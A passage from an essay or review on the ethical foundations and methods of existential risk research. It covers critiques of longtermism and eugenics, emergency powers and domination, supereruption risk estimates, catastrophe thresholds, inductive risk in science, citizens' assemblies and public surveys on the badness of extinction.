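Beard and Torres report that the philosopher Adrian Currie defines an existential risk as a threat to the existence of some thing, so we always have to say which thing. By this definition, the conquest was an existential catastrophe for the peoples it destroyed, although humanity survived it. Several of Ord's reasons for protecting humanity also apply to a people, because its members inherit a culture from their ancestors and the people's destruction closes off everything it might have become. Someone who finds those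 reasons convincing has grounds to treat genocide as more than a large number of deaths.

Mitchell and Chaudhury's argument does not show that human extinction is only a Western concern, since a plague that killed everyone would end Indigenous worlds too. The argument works better against the fear that "civilisation" will collapse, because the end of a state can mean something different to its rulers than to the people it taxes and conscripts.

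Højme draws on *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1944), in which the German philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer argued that Enlightenment thinkers set out to free people from myths but created new ones. These thinkers grouped different things under universal concepts, treated whatever the concepts left out as unimportant, and gave mathematics an authority that nobody was allowed to question. Højme thinks Bostrom repeats the pattern when he groups all people, and their possible successors, under one concept and then multiplies lives by probabilities until one cause outweighs all the others. On Højme's account, this overlooks people whom the American philosopher Judith Butler calls ungrievable, such as those with no secure food or shelter, whose deaths are hardly seen as a loss.

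Højme is right that somebody had to decide what to count before the multiplication could start. But he overstates Parfit's view. He says Parfit considered extinction infinitely worse than a disaster that leaves a few survivors, but Parfit claimed only that the difference was very great. Universal concepts have also often helped the people whom others left out. British campaigners against slavery made a medallion of a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" Their appeal works only if "man" covers everyone. We rely on the same idea when we complain that a colonial government did not treat its subjects as human beings.

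### Enhancement and eugenics

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, the co-author of the field's history, argue that seven overlapping movements grew out of the eugenics of the early twentieth century. TESCREAL is an acronym for these movements, which include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and US state governments sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later.

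An important difference between transhumanism and eugenics is who makes the choice. Schuster and Woods quote Bostrom's view that adults should decide for themselves which enhancements to use and that parents should normally decide for their children. Eugenicists backed by the state gave people no such choice. Højme notes that Bostrom traces transhumanism to the liberal tradition of John Stuart Mill and treats the Holocaust as a warning.

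Gebru and Torres can reply that the movements use different methods but share the premise that some kinds of human mind are better than others and that we should aim for more of the better kind. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom considered "dysgenic" pressures a possible existential risk, because intelligent people might have too few children for an advanced civilisation to last. He thought that such changes were too slow to matter and that genetic engineering would overtake them. Still, the worry makes sense only if one already sees people with less education and more children as a potential threat.

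Free choice may also fail to protect people. Schuster and Woods point out that a technology can be widely available without being free or equally shared. If rich parents could buy their children better memories and longer lives, poorer parents might feel they had to go into debt to keep up. Cremer and Kemp fear a biological caste system in which an enhanced elite rules everyone else. Transhumanists who want to avoid this have to say who will pay for enhancement and who will be allowed to refuse it.

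The accusation applies to existential risk research only where enhancement is part of what makes the future valuable. It has some force against Bostrom's early work, in which a permanent failure to become posthuman could be a catastrophe. It has almost no force against Parfit's comparison of the two wars or Scheffler's claim that the value of our lives depends on others coming after us, since neither mentions enhancement.

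### Whether the charge reaches every idea of flourishing

Cremer and Kemp describe the techno-utopian approach as an ideal type, a simplified model that no single author has to match. This is a reasonable way to study a movement, but it makes it easy to blame one author for another's views. MacAskill, for example, has written at length about the danger of permanent rule by one group. Logos accepts that he is right to worry about powerful people using AI to fix their values in place, and then asks why he "side[s] so instinctively with the powerful".

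Its answer depends on how MacAskill explains moral progress. In *What We Owe the Future* he argues that Britain abolished slavery mainly because campaigners changed people's moral attitudes. He rejects the historian Eric Williams's 1944 thesis that slavery ended when it stopped being profitable. Logos objects that MacAskill uses figures from Robin Blackburn, a historian who considers his own work consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. MacAskill also tells the story of Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who campaigned against slavery, without mentioning that Lay opposed the values of the marketplace as well.

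This affects how we should see rich donors as well as the history of slavery. A rich donor can help by paying for books and institutes if societies improve because people hear better arguments, but may be one of the people to overcome if societies improve because people without power force changes on those who have it. But Logos treats MacAskill's view as more one-sided than it is, at least in his later work. Forethought's research on the long-term future credits strikes and protests with a large role in past moral progress.

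The charge has less force against accounts of flourishing that specify what every person is entitled to. Nussbaum's list includes a say in politics and doesn't mention superintelligence or space. Such accounts can still leave people out. Colebrook's essay is about disability, and a list that makes reasoning and planning one's life part of any good human life may imply that people with severe cognitive disabilities can't flourish. Supporters of the capabilities approach have argued about this for years. They usually answer that a society owes these people more help, not less concern, but they still have to explain why the standard should be the same for everyone.

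### Speaking for humanity in an emergency

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, focus more on how people use the concepts. They use a theory from security studies about how an issue leaves ordinary politics. In this theory, a politician says that something we value is in mortal danger, and if the audience agrees, the politician can take measures the audience would normally reject. The thing in danger is usually the nation, and Hobson and Corry ask what happens when it is humanity.

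They argue that humanity has no government, so some particular group has to speak for it, and the strongest states are best placed to do so. Those states' policies could then be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They also expect trouble from replacing threats with risks. A threat such as an invading army is close and eventually ends, but a risk may lie far in the future and never quite disappear, so emergency measures against it may never end either.

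Some historical evidence supports these fears. Cremer and Kemp cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later relied on for surveillance of communications. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disasters. Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. Because of the danger of a sudden attack, Americans let the president alone order a nuclear strike and accepted a great deal of military secrecy. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry calls the result a "thermonuclear monarchy".

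Cremer and Kemp fear that existential risk research will encourage more of this. Their main example is Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might destroy civilisation by default. He describes a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while officers watch for anyone building a dangerous weapon. Cremer and Kemp go too far in calling this his "preferred solution". Bostrom says that such surveillance might be necessary if such an invention exists, and he treats this as one reason to weigh against others, including the danger of tyranny. Their better point is that an aspiring dictator would quote the solution without the condition.

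Cremer and Kemp make a similar case about technological progress. Bostrom has conjectured that humanity will eventually develop every important technology if research does not stop. Readers tend to forget this condition and conclude that nobody can stop a dangerous technology, a belief that suits whoever is building it. Their counterexample is weather modification. After the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies during the Vietnam War, governments agreed in 1976 to ban its military use, and research on it seems to have declined.

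Ord and MacAskill have tried to prevent their ideas from being used to excuse wrongdoing. In *The Precipice*, Ord warns readers against fanaticism, acting without integrity and taking irreversible steps on their own. MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* that calculations in favour of doing harm for a good cause are almost never right in practice, and that the harm may be wrong even if the calculation is correct. These warnings answer the accusation that either of them would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny gain in safety, but they do less to limit what others might do. On Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point would save a billion lives in expectation. Somebody who accepts the estimate and ignores the warnings could use this calculation to justify killing as many people.

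But other ideals could be abused too. Cremer and Kemp compare the techno-utopian approach to the writings of Marx, which Stalin twisted to justify a brutal dictatorship. Marx wanted to end exploitation, so if his example shows that a theory about the long-term future can be dangerous, it shows that a theory of justice can be too. People who believe that climate change is an emergency can also ask for emergency powers. The possibility of abuse is therefore a reason to limit what anyone may do in an emergency, whatever values they hold.

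### Freedom from domination

Many of the critics think the field should instead start from justice between the people who create catastrophic risks, those who profit from them and those who suffer from them. One way to develop this view draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's life as they please, without having to answer for it. A slave with a kind master is dominated even if he is never whipped, because his master could whip him at any time.

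By this standard, the power to launch nuclear weapons is already an injustice, because eight billion people live at the mercy of a few officials, most of whom they can't vote for or remove. This is wrong even if the officials are wise and never launch a missile. The argument doesn't depend on how many people might live in the future or on war being likely. It also gives ordinary people a claim against the powerful, whom longtermists often encourage to act on everyone's behalf.

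Some of the futures that were hard to judge on other accounts are easier to judge by the standard of justice. A permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe even if its subjects are comfortable, because nobody can hold the rulers to account. The quiet world with fair institutions is a success. Pre-emptive war against a state that builds a dangerous machine is harder to judge, because the state puts other countries at its mercy, but so do the countries that decide by themselves to attack it.

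Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to examine any policy the field recommends, and ordinary citizens to approve it. They argue that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, and that voters will not accept large risks to their own lives. Democracies seldom fight one another, but political scientists disagree about whether they are more peaceful in general. Voters in one country may also be willing to put people in another at risk. The United States produced about 25% of all carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017, and the countries of the European Union and Britain another 22%. Most of these countries were democracies for much of that time. If everyone who bears a risk should have a say in it, national elections are not enough.

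### How injustice is said to cause catastrophe

Jones (2023) argues in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* that injustice also makes catastrophes more likely, which would give people who care only about survival a reason to oppose it too. She thinks researchers have paid too much attention to error, such as a laboratory leak, and to terror, such as an attack by a cult. Both concern individuals, and neither explains why whole societies keep doing things they know are dangerous.

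Jones's main example is climate change. Between 1990 and 2015, the richest tenth of the world's people were responsible for 52% of carbon emissions and the poorest half for 7%, so a person in the richest tenth emitted on average about 37 times as much as one in the poorest half. Poor countries suffer more of the damage and can afford less protection from it. Jones complains that researchers, including Ord, treat the problem as the sum of small choices by everyone in the world, which hides this difference.

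The difference can be dangerous as well as unfair, because people have reason to cause more harm when they can more easily pass it on to others. Suppose a project would earn its owners $10 billion and cause $60 billion of damage, of which the owners would bear a tenth. They would gain $4 billion by going ahead, while the world as a whole would lose $50 billion. They would stop only if they had to bear more than a sixth of the damage.

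Injustice also makes people more vulnerable once a disaster begins. On average, developing countries spend more than a tenth of government revenue on debt repayments, and a few spend as much as 70%, which leaves less for flood defences or hospitals. After a storm they often have to borrow again to rebuild. Beard gives examples of the same approach elsewhere in the field, where researchers have found that the way people build critical infrastructure makes volcanoes and asteroids more dangerous than they need to be.

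Finally, injustice makes it harder for governments to cooperate. Jones argues that rich countries spent decades playing down their responsibility for climate change, and that poorer countries stopped trusting them. Many poor countries now make part of their promised emissions cuts conditional on financial help. She hopes negotiators will address fairness from the start when they turn to newer risks.

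The history of climate treaties is less encouraging than this suggests. For the sake of fairness, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for industrialised countries. Months before governments agreed to it, the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that did not also bind developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. A treaty that poor countries think fair may fail because a powerful country thinks it unfair. This is a further complaint against the powerful, but it also means that a more just treaty does not always lead to more effective cooperation.

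They can also conflict. If everyone in the poorest half of the world had emitted as much as the average person between 1990 and 2015, and nobody else had cut back, total emissions would have been 43% higher. Raising the poor to the average makes the climate safer only if the rich cut their emissions by more. Climate policies can also hurt the poor. Jones describes how dams have driven marginalised communities from their land and how turning crops into fuel has raised the price of food. She wants governments to design policies that avoid such effects, for example by retraining coal miners before the mines close.

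Jones uses climate change as a case study and says researchers need to do similar work on nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, volcanoes and AI. Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) covers much wider evidence, describing the rise and fall of more than 400 societies over five thousand years. Kemp calls a society a "Goliath" when a few people control the rest through violence and the threat of it. Such societies arose where rulers could seize stored grain, keep the best weapons for themselves and stop people from moving away. As the rulers took more, he argues, they fought one another for status, impoverished their subjects and damaged the land, until a drought or an invasion was enough to bring the society down.

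Kemp thinks many ordinary people were better off after such collapses, and notes that people grew taller and healthier after the fall of Rome. He doesn't expect a collapse today to have the same effect, because states now form a single global system with nuclear weapons and few of us know how to grow our own food. He argues that a small number of governments and companies produce most of the catastrophic risk. To reduce it, he proposes a $10 million limit on personal wealth and citizens' juries with real authority.

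His history makes it plausible that inequality weakens societies, but it can't show how much. Nearly all large states have been unequal, including those that lasted for centuries, and records of how wealth was divided in the ancient world are patchy. A society breaking up into villages is also very different from a species dying out. The best evidence that domination raises the risk of extinction is more recent and direct, which is that a few governments built nuclear weapons without consulting the rest of the world.

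### Whether justice needs an account of living well

Some catastrophes involve no injustice. If an asteroid that no astronomer could have seen killed everyone at once, and there were no shelters whose places could be allocated unfairly, nobody would have wronged anyone else. To explain why this would be terrible, those who defend justice as the basis for existential risk research have to say that the victims lost something good.

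Equality alone gives even stranger results. Cremer and Kemp cite the historian Walter Scheidel, who found that inequality within countries tends to grow until a great war, a revolution, a plague or the collapse of the state reduces it. The Black Death, for example, raised the wages of the labourers who survived it. Someone who cared only about equality might have to welcome such a disaster. A world without people would also be free of domination. Supporters of justice don't think this way, because they want people to be equals in lives worth living.

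They also need to know what people should have equal shares of. Sen asked this question in the lecture that introduced capabilities, and his answer was a partial account of what makes a life go well. Jones has to assume an account like this when she says that losing a home to a reservoir is a harm and that a miner needs good work as well as an income. Her assumptions are modest, people from very different cultures could accept them, and they are much easier to defend than the claim that humanity should fill the galaxy with digital minds.

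Schuster and Woods suggest starting instead from the philosopher Hans Jonas, a Jewish student of Heidegger's who left Germany in 1933. Jonas argued that new technology had given human beings a new duty to leave later generations a world they can live in, and in which they can still take responsibility for one another. The duty doesn't require us to give them a utopia or end all suffering. It gives humanity a reason to continue that doesn't grow with the number of people, and it forbids the present generation from making permanent choices on behalf of later ones.

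Jonas wanted the future world to contain "a mankind worthy of the human name", and somebody would have to judge who is worthy. Colonial governments often made that judgement about other people. A defender of Jonas could set the standard as low as possible and ask only that people can hold one another to account. Even that standard rests on a view of what it is to live well, though one the powerless can use against the powerful.

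## Studying catastrophe without first settling the ethics

Each of the foundations, including justice, depends on some view of what makes a life good. People are unlikely to agree on one soon, but researchers may not have to wait until they do. A utilitarian, a Thomist and someone who wants humanity to die out peacefully should all get the same date for the ash from an ancient eruption. If most of the field's questions are like this one, its members need to share facts and methods but not an ethics.

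### Four subjects in place of one

Cremer and Kemp think the usual definitions of existential risk mix questions that researchers should study separately. They propose four subjects, two mainly philosophical and two mainly scientific. The questions and experts in this table are inferences from their short descriptions of those subjects.

| Subject | What it covers | A typical question | Who can judge the answers |
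|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction ethics | Whether human extinction would be bad, and why | Would a voluntary, childless ending wrong anyone? | Philosophers, theologians and anyone else who can follow the arguments |
| Existential ethics | Which forms of society are good, now and in the far future | Would a fair world without new technology be a success? | The same people, and those who would live in that society |
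| Catastrophic risks | What could cause a global catastrophe, and how likely it is | How often do the largest volcanoes erupt? | Geologists, climate scientists, crop scientists |
| Extinction risks | What makes extinction more likely, including lesser catastrophes | Could the survivors of a global famine die out? | The same scientists, with population biologists and archaeologists |

Under this division, a volcanologist's knowledge of how often volcanoes erupt gives her opinion about unborn generations no extra weight, and a moral philosopher has no special insight into eruption rates. The division would also prevent a common mistake. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate for this century as the chance of extinction, although it also covers unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia. Someone who sees nothing terrible in a permanent return to foraging would want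 to exclude that outcome, but can't do so with a single combined figure.

Cremer and Kemp would also ask how much a hazard adds to the chance of extinction in the world as it is, and by what routes, rather than whether it "is" an existential risk. They reason that the harm also depends on things like food supplies and how governments respond. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. They asked experts which of 302 known hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe, a question the experts could answer without saying how much the distant future matters. They used 254 of the responses. The resulting list had ten hazards, including pandemics, armed conflict and infrastructure failure. The only geological one was the gas and fine particles from volcanoes.

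The division leaves out permanent tyranny. A regime that nobody can ever remove isn't extinction, and it might kill too few people to count as a catastrophe. Some of the ethics therefore has to come before the study of this risk. Cremer and Kemp suggest that existential ethics could begin by describing dystopias that most moral theories reject. Other researchers could then estimate how likely those are.

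### A supereruption

A supereruption throws out at least 10^15 kilograms of magma, which leaves about a thousand cubic kilometres of deposits. Geologists have identified 47 of them, the latest at Taupō in New Zealand about 26,500 years ago. The American research organisation RAND (2024) reviewed estimates of their frequency, which range from once in 714,000 years to once in 14,300. The estimated intervals have become shorter as researchers allowed for deposits that have eroded or lie buried, and began to count layers of volcanic sulphur in polar ice. RAND settles on about once in 15,000 years, or one chance in 150 per century.

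Fast flows of hot gas and rock would kill almost everyone within about 100 kilometres. If the volcano were in the central United States, ash could ruin perhaps 95% of the country's maize and soybeans. The country grows 32% of the world's maize and 28% of its soybeans. Sulphur in the upper atmosphere would then reflect sunlight and cool the planet for up to three years. RAND expects the immediate effects to kill tens of millions of people at most, and the longer-term effects to kill hundreds of millions or billions.

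Scientists dispute some questions about catastrophe without mentioning ethics. One post on an effective altruism forum, *Supervolcanoes tail risk has been exaggerated*, put a single number on the danger. A volcanologist agreed that an eruption alone was extremely unlikely to cause extinction, but replied that the number relied on one new climate-modelling paper and that another paper would give a completely different picture. Better models and more data could settle that argument.

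Another dispute comes from comparing estimates of two different events. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the same UN office, Sundaram and Mani (2025) contrast Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 with an estimate of one in six for a civilisation-threatening eruption this century, and suggest that Ord's figure may be far too low. But one in six is roughly the chance of an eruption about a tenth the size of a supereruption, one step down the scale. RAND reports that these smaller eruptions happen once or twice in a thousand years, which makes the chance per century between 10% and 18%. Ord was estimating the chance that an eruption permanently destroys humanity's potential, so both figures could be right. At RAND's rate for supereruptions, Ord's estimate implies that about one in 67 would be an existential catastrophe.

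Mani, Tzachor and Cole argue in *Global Catastrophic Risk From Low Magnitude Volcanic Eruptions* that an eruption's size is a poor guide to its danger, because shipping lanes, undersea cables and other vital systems are clustered near some active volcanoes. This too is a question for geologists and engineers.

Ethics matters again when someone has to decide how much to spend. Open Philanthropy looked into large volcanic eruptions and noted that nobody can prevent them, but that research might improve forecasts and reduce the harm. Suppose a supereruption would kill a billion people, and food stores would halve the death toll. At one eruption every 15,000 years, the stores would save about 33,000 lives a year in expectation. A donor who could save a life elsewhere for $5,000 should pay up to $167 million a year for the stores. A government that will spend $10 million to save a life should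 pay up to $333 billion a year.

The answer changes again if future people count. Suppose that one supereruption in a million would lead to extinction. If we count 10^16 future lives, that possibility adds an expected loss of about 670,000 lives a year, ten times the expected loss from the billion deaths, but it adds almost nothing if we count only the living. Two people who accept the same geological estimates can therefore disagree about whether to study the worst case or the likely one.

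### Definitions without value words

Greaves calls a definition purely descriptive if it avoids evaluative concepts such as "desirable". Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her that defining existential catastrophe this way might have advantages. Some scientists discourage openly evaluative language, and people with different values might find a neutral term easier to share.

Greaves is unconvinced, because researchers can use an evaluative concept to choose which events to study and then study those events in neutral terms. A descriptive definition doesn't end the disagreement either. People who use one will agree about which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are, while people who use an evaluative definition will agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. She thinks neither kind is clearly better for discussion.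 A descriptive definition does have an advantage for estimating probabilities, because two teams can at least check that they are counting the same thing.

She also says that people who replace value words with descriptive ones pick out the cases that seem most important to them, and so rely on their own values and their own beliefs about the facts. An example is Bostrom's benchmark of technological maturity, by which the quiet world counts as a catastrophe.

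Extinction is the only purely descriptive definition Greaves finds in the literature, but it also involves choices. RAND notes that some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people are left, and that people disagree about whether minds uploaded to computers would still be human. Greaves also requires the extinction to be "premature", which depends on a judgment about how long humanity ought to last.

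### Thresholds in law and at the United Nations

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022. The Act, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, uses "existential risk" only for the possibility of human extinction. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. Neither definition includes a number of deaths, so officials have to decide for themselves what counts as a setback to civilisation.

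Researchers have been more willing to use numbers. Sundaram and Mani describe three thresholds. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed ten million deaths or $10 trillion in losses. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, proposed the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. In 2022 Kemp and colleagues proposed a quarter, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Sundaram and Mani adopt the 10% figure, or a change in humanity's future trajectory. Stauffer and colleagues use the same threshold, and both groups admit that the number is arbitrary.

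| Disaster | Deaths | Share of the world's people | 10 million | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 7 to 20 million | 0.1% to 0.25% | Depends on the estimate | No | No |
| Influenza of 1918 | Up to 100 million | Up to 5.4% | Yes | No | No |
| Conquest of the Americas, to 1600 | About 56 million | About 10% | Yes | Borderline | No |
| A supereruption | Hundreds of millions to billions | A few per cent or far more | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |

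Each threshold reflects a view about what matters. A percentage threshold gives each death less weight as the population grows. The 100 million deaths that were 5.4% of humanity in 1918 would be 1.25% today. A fixed number gives each death the same weight in any century, but it would exclude a disaster that killed nine million people when the world population was only fifty million. Neither kind of threshold, on its own, covers a regime that enslaves people without killing them.

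RAND points out that cancer kills about ten million people a year, and heart disease and strokes kill more than twenty million, so both would pass the lowest threshold every year. Researchers leave these diseases out because they are looking for something new or sudden. That is a sensible way to divide up the work, but it doesn't show that preventing a death from cancer is less urgent.

RAND, which assessed risks including asteroids and volcanoes to meet the Act, decided that deaths alone were too narrow a measure. It also considered damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities, a concept from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of living well. RAND admits that lost capability is the hardest of the four to define. It hoped for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral views accept the same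 arrangement for their own reasons.

### How much evidence is enough

The choice of a threshold is a fairly visible value judgement, but science also involves less visible ones. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis beyond all doubt. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner argued that how strong it needs to be should depend on how serious a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

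Suppose volcanologists have to decide whether to announce that an eruption is coming. If a false alarm costs $1 billion and a missed eruption costs $99 billion, they should announce it once the chance passes 1%. If a missed eruption costs only $9 billion, they should wait until the chance passes 10%. Readings that put the chance at 5% would justify an announcement in the first case but not in the second.

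Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. This is often good advice. For example, one study in the RAND review estimates that a supereruption happens every 17,000 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 5,200 to 48,000 years, and a government can decide what to do with that range.

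Rudner had already considered the reply that scientists can just report probabilities. A scientist who reports a probability has accepted that it has that value, and so must still decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showed that such choices begin as early as the classification of evidence. Her main example was a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, in rats. Pathologists disagreed about which of the same liver slides showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as tumours makes needless regulation more likely, while leaving them out makes it more likely that people will get cancer.

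Researchers face similar choices with ice cores. The shortest estimated interval between supereruptions, 14,300 years, is based on three eruptions, two of which geologists have not found in the rock. If the sulphur layers in the ice attributed to those two came from smaller eruptions of unusually sulphur-rich magma, only one supereruption is left, and the interval triples to about 43,000 years. A researcher has a reason to count the doubtful layers if they fear complacency, or to leave them out if they fear wasting money. They can publish both results, but they can't publish every combination of the dozens of such choices in a long analysis.

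In Douglas's view, values may help decide how much evidence to demand, but they must not take the place of evidence. A volcanologist's hope for a bigger grant, for example, does not justify counting a doubtful layer.

### Scientific claims that contain a value

Values also enter through the words in a hypothesis. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, calls such hypotheses mixed claims. A mixed claim says that one thing causes or is correlated with another, where defining at least one of them requires a value judgement. "Unemployment lowers well-being" is an example, because testing it requires deciding what well-being is.

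Whether a supereruption would make civilisation collapse probably depends on what counts as collapse. RAND says collapse involves a rapid loss of social stability, usually with many deaths, economic decline and the break-up of governments. Yet Kemp's history of past societies suggests that many ordinary people became healthier after their rulers fell. A researcher who measures collapse by whether the state survives may get a different answer from one who measures it by how well farmers eat.

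Alexandrova thinks mixed claims can still be good science. She wants scientists to state the values behind their measures, check whether people dispute those values and, if they do, consult the people the research concerns. Her advice fits existential risk research well, although that research concerns everybody.

Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective and value-laden, so these arguments don't refute them. The values that remain in the scientific half of their division are also smaller and easier to find. A volcanologist has to decide which mistakes to fear most, but not whether the quiet world is a failure. A reader who dislikes the 10% threshold can apply 5% to the same model, but can't correct an estimate of lost potential without knowing what its author valued and by how much. Readers gain this advantage only if researchers publish the whole range of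 outcomes, rather than just whether a hazard is "existential".

### Asking the public

Even a careful risk analysis doesn't settle which risks are worth taking, so Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to have a say. An assembly has a deadline, unlike the ideal reflection some philosophers imagine, and it would make the field less dependent on the judgement of a small elite.

Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually invite thousands of people at random. From those who accept, they draw a group that matches the population in age, sex, education and region. Members receive a fee or expenses. They hear from experts and campaigners, question them, and discuss the subject in small groups with someone to keep the conversation fair. They then write recommendations and vote on them.

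France held one of the best-known assemblies in 2019 and 2020, after protests over fuel taxes. The organisers recruited 150 people by calling telephone numbers at random. The government asked them how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The members met for seven long weekends over about nine months and agreed on 149 proposals. President Macron rejected three and promised to take the rest forward, but ministers and parliament weakened many of them. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, and the law of 2021 set the limit at two and a half. When the members met again to judge how well the government had taken up their proposals, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of ten.

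This suggests that ordinary people can work through a technical subject and propose strict measures that would affect their own lives. It also shows that an assembly can do little if politicians are free to ignore it.

The public can exercise more direct control over research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA, a new way of joining genes from different organisms. The city appointed a board of eight residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. The board could have recommended a ban, but it unanimously recommended that the work go ahead with stricter safeguards than the federal guidelines required, and the council agreed.

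Both bodies depended on non-members to set the question and invite the experts, and whoever does this can influence the result. Small groups can also miss small minorities. If 1% of a country holds some view, a randomly drawn assembly of 150 has a 22% chance of including nobody who holds it. Most people who are invited also decline, and organisers can match the group to the population on age and education but not on every reason someone might agree to give up their weekends.

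The public may also fear the wrong things. Cremer and Kemp mention the complaint that citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If an assembly votes against nuclear power and the country burns more coal instead, its caution has made another danger worse. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking members to compare whole policies, including the risks of doing nothing.

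An assembly is also slow, and a government can't spend nine months consulting people after the harvest has failed. It could ask them beforehand how much food to store and who should receive it first.

### People who have no seat

Other countries would have a strong interest in the answer. An American assembly might sensibly vote to stop exporting grain after a supereruption, and people in countries that import it would starve. A national vote can't make such a decision legitimate for the people it harms.

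In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly tried to include everyone by choosing 100 people in a worldwide lottery to discuss the climate, and they presented the results at that year's UN summit. Each member stood for about 80 million people, so a country of ten million had only a 12% chance of a seat. No government had to follow the assembly's recommendations.

Future people can't take part at all. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, organisers asked some residents to plan as if they were living there in 2060. These residents gave more thought to long-term needs than a group that planned as themselves, but they were still present-day people imagining what future residents would want.

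It is also unclear how many seats future people should have. If we allot seats by number of lives and expect 10^16 more, everyone now alive would share about a ten-thousandth of one seat in an assembly of 150. Giving present and future people equal numbers of seats would be a compromise with no obvious principle behind it. Some of the future people will exist only if the assembly decides one way, which is a strange basis for a vote. Under Finneron-Burns's contractualism, people who may never be born would get no seats, while someone who counts every future life equally would struggle to justify giving the living even one.

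## What people say they value about survival and the future

Researchers have begun to ask people alive today what they want for the future. The answers bear on two factual claims. Critics of existential risk research say that few people share the values behind it, and writers who start from flourishing often assume that people everywhere have roughly the same idea of a good life.

### Parfit's comparison, put to the public

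Parfit guessed that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and a war that kills nearly everyone than between that war and extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the last two.

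Different groups read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, readers were reminded that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. In the utopian version, unless everyone died, humanity would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

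| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit correctly predicted that most people would at first see a greater difference between peace and a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity than between that catastrophe and extinction. Many people agreed with his view that the second difference is greater once they read about what extinction would prevent. Responses to versions in which zebras are killed or humans are sterilized suggest that people otherwise concentrate on the victims, although the American result for sterilization could be due to chance.

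The responses to the utopian version do not show that three quarters of the British public are total utilitarians. Participants read that the future would be excellent, whereas Americans in an earlier part of the research expected it to be about as good as the present. The utopian version also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the plain version did not mention. Some people may have changed their answers because they care about science and art, as Knutzen does, rather than because they wanted as much total happiness as possible.

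The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including 17% of the British group and a third of the students who read the plain version. People might give other answers if the question used Parfit's figure of 99% instead of 80%. With eight billion people alive, going from 99% to 100% adds 80 million deaths, compared with 1.6 billion when going from 80% to 100%.

### Preventing extinction against other goals

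More recent surveys suggest that most people think extinction would be bad but do not consider preventing it the top priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that between 66% and 69% of people in two American samples thought extinction within a century would be bad, as did 70% of a Chinese sample of only 143 people. Between 6% and 9% in each sample thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. This mix of reasons is closer to Ord's list of grounds than to any single moral theory.

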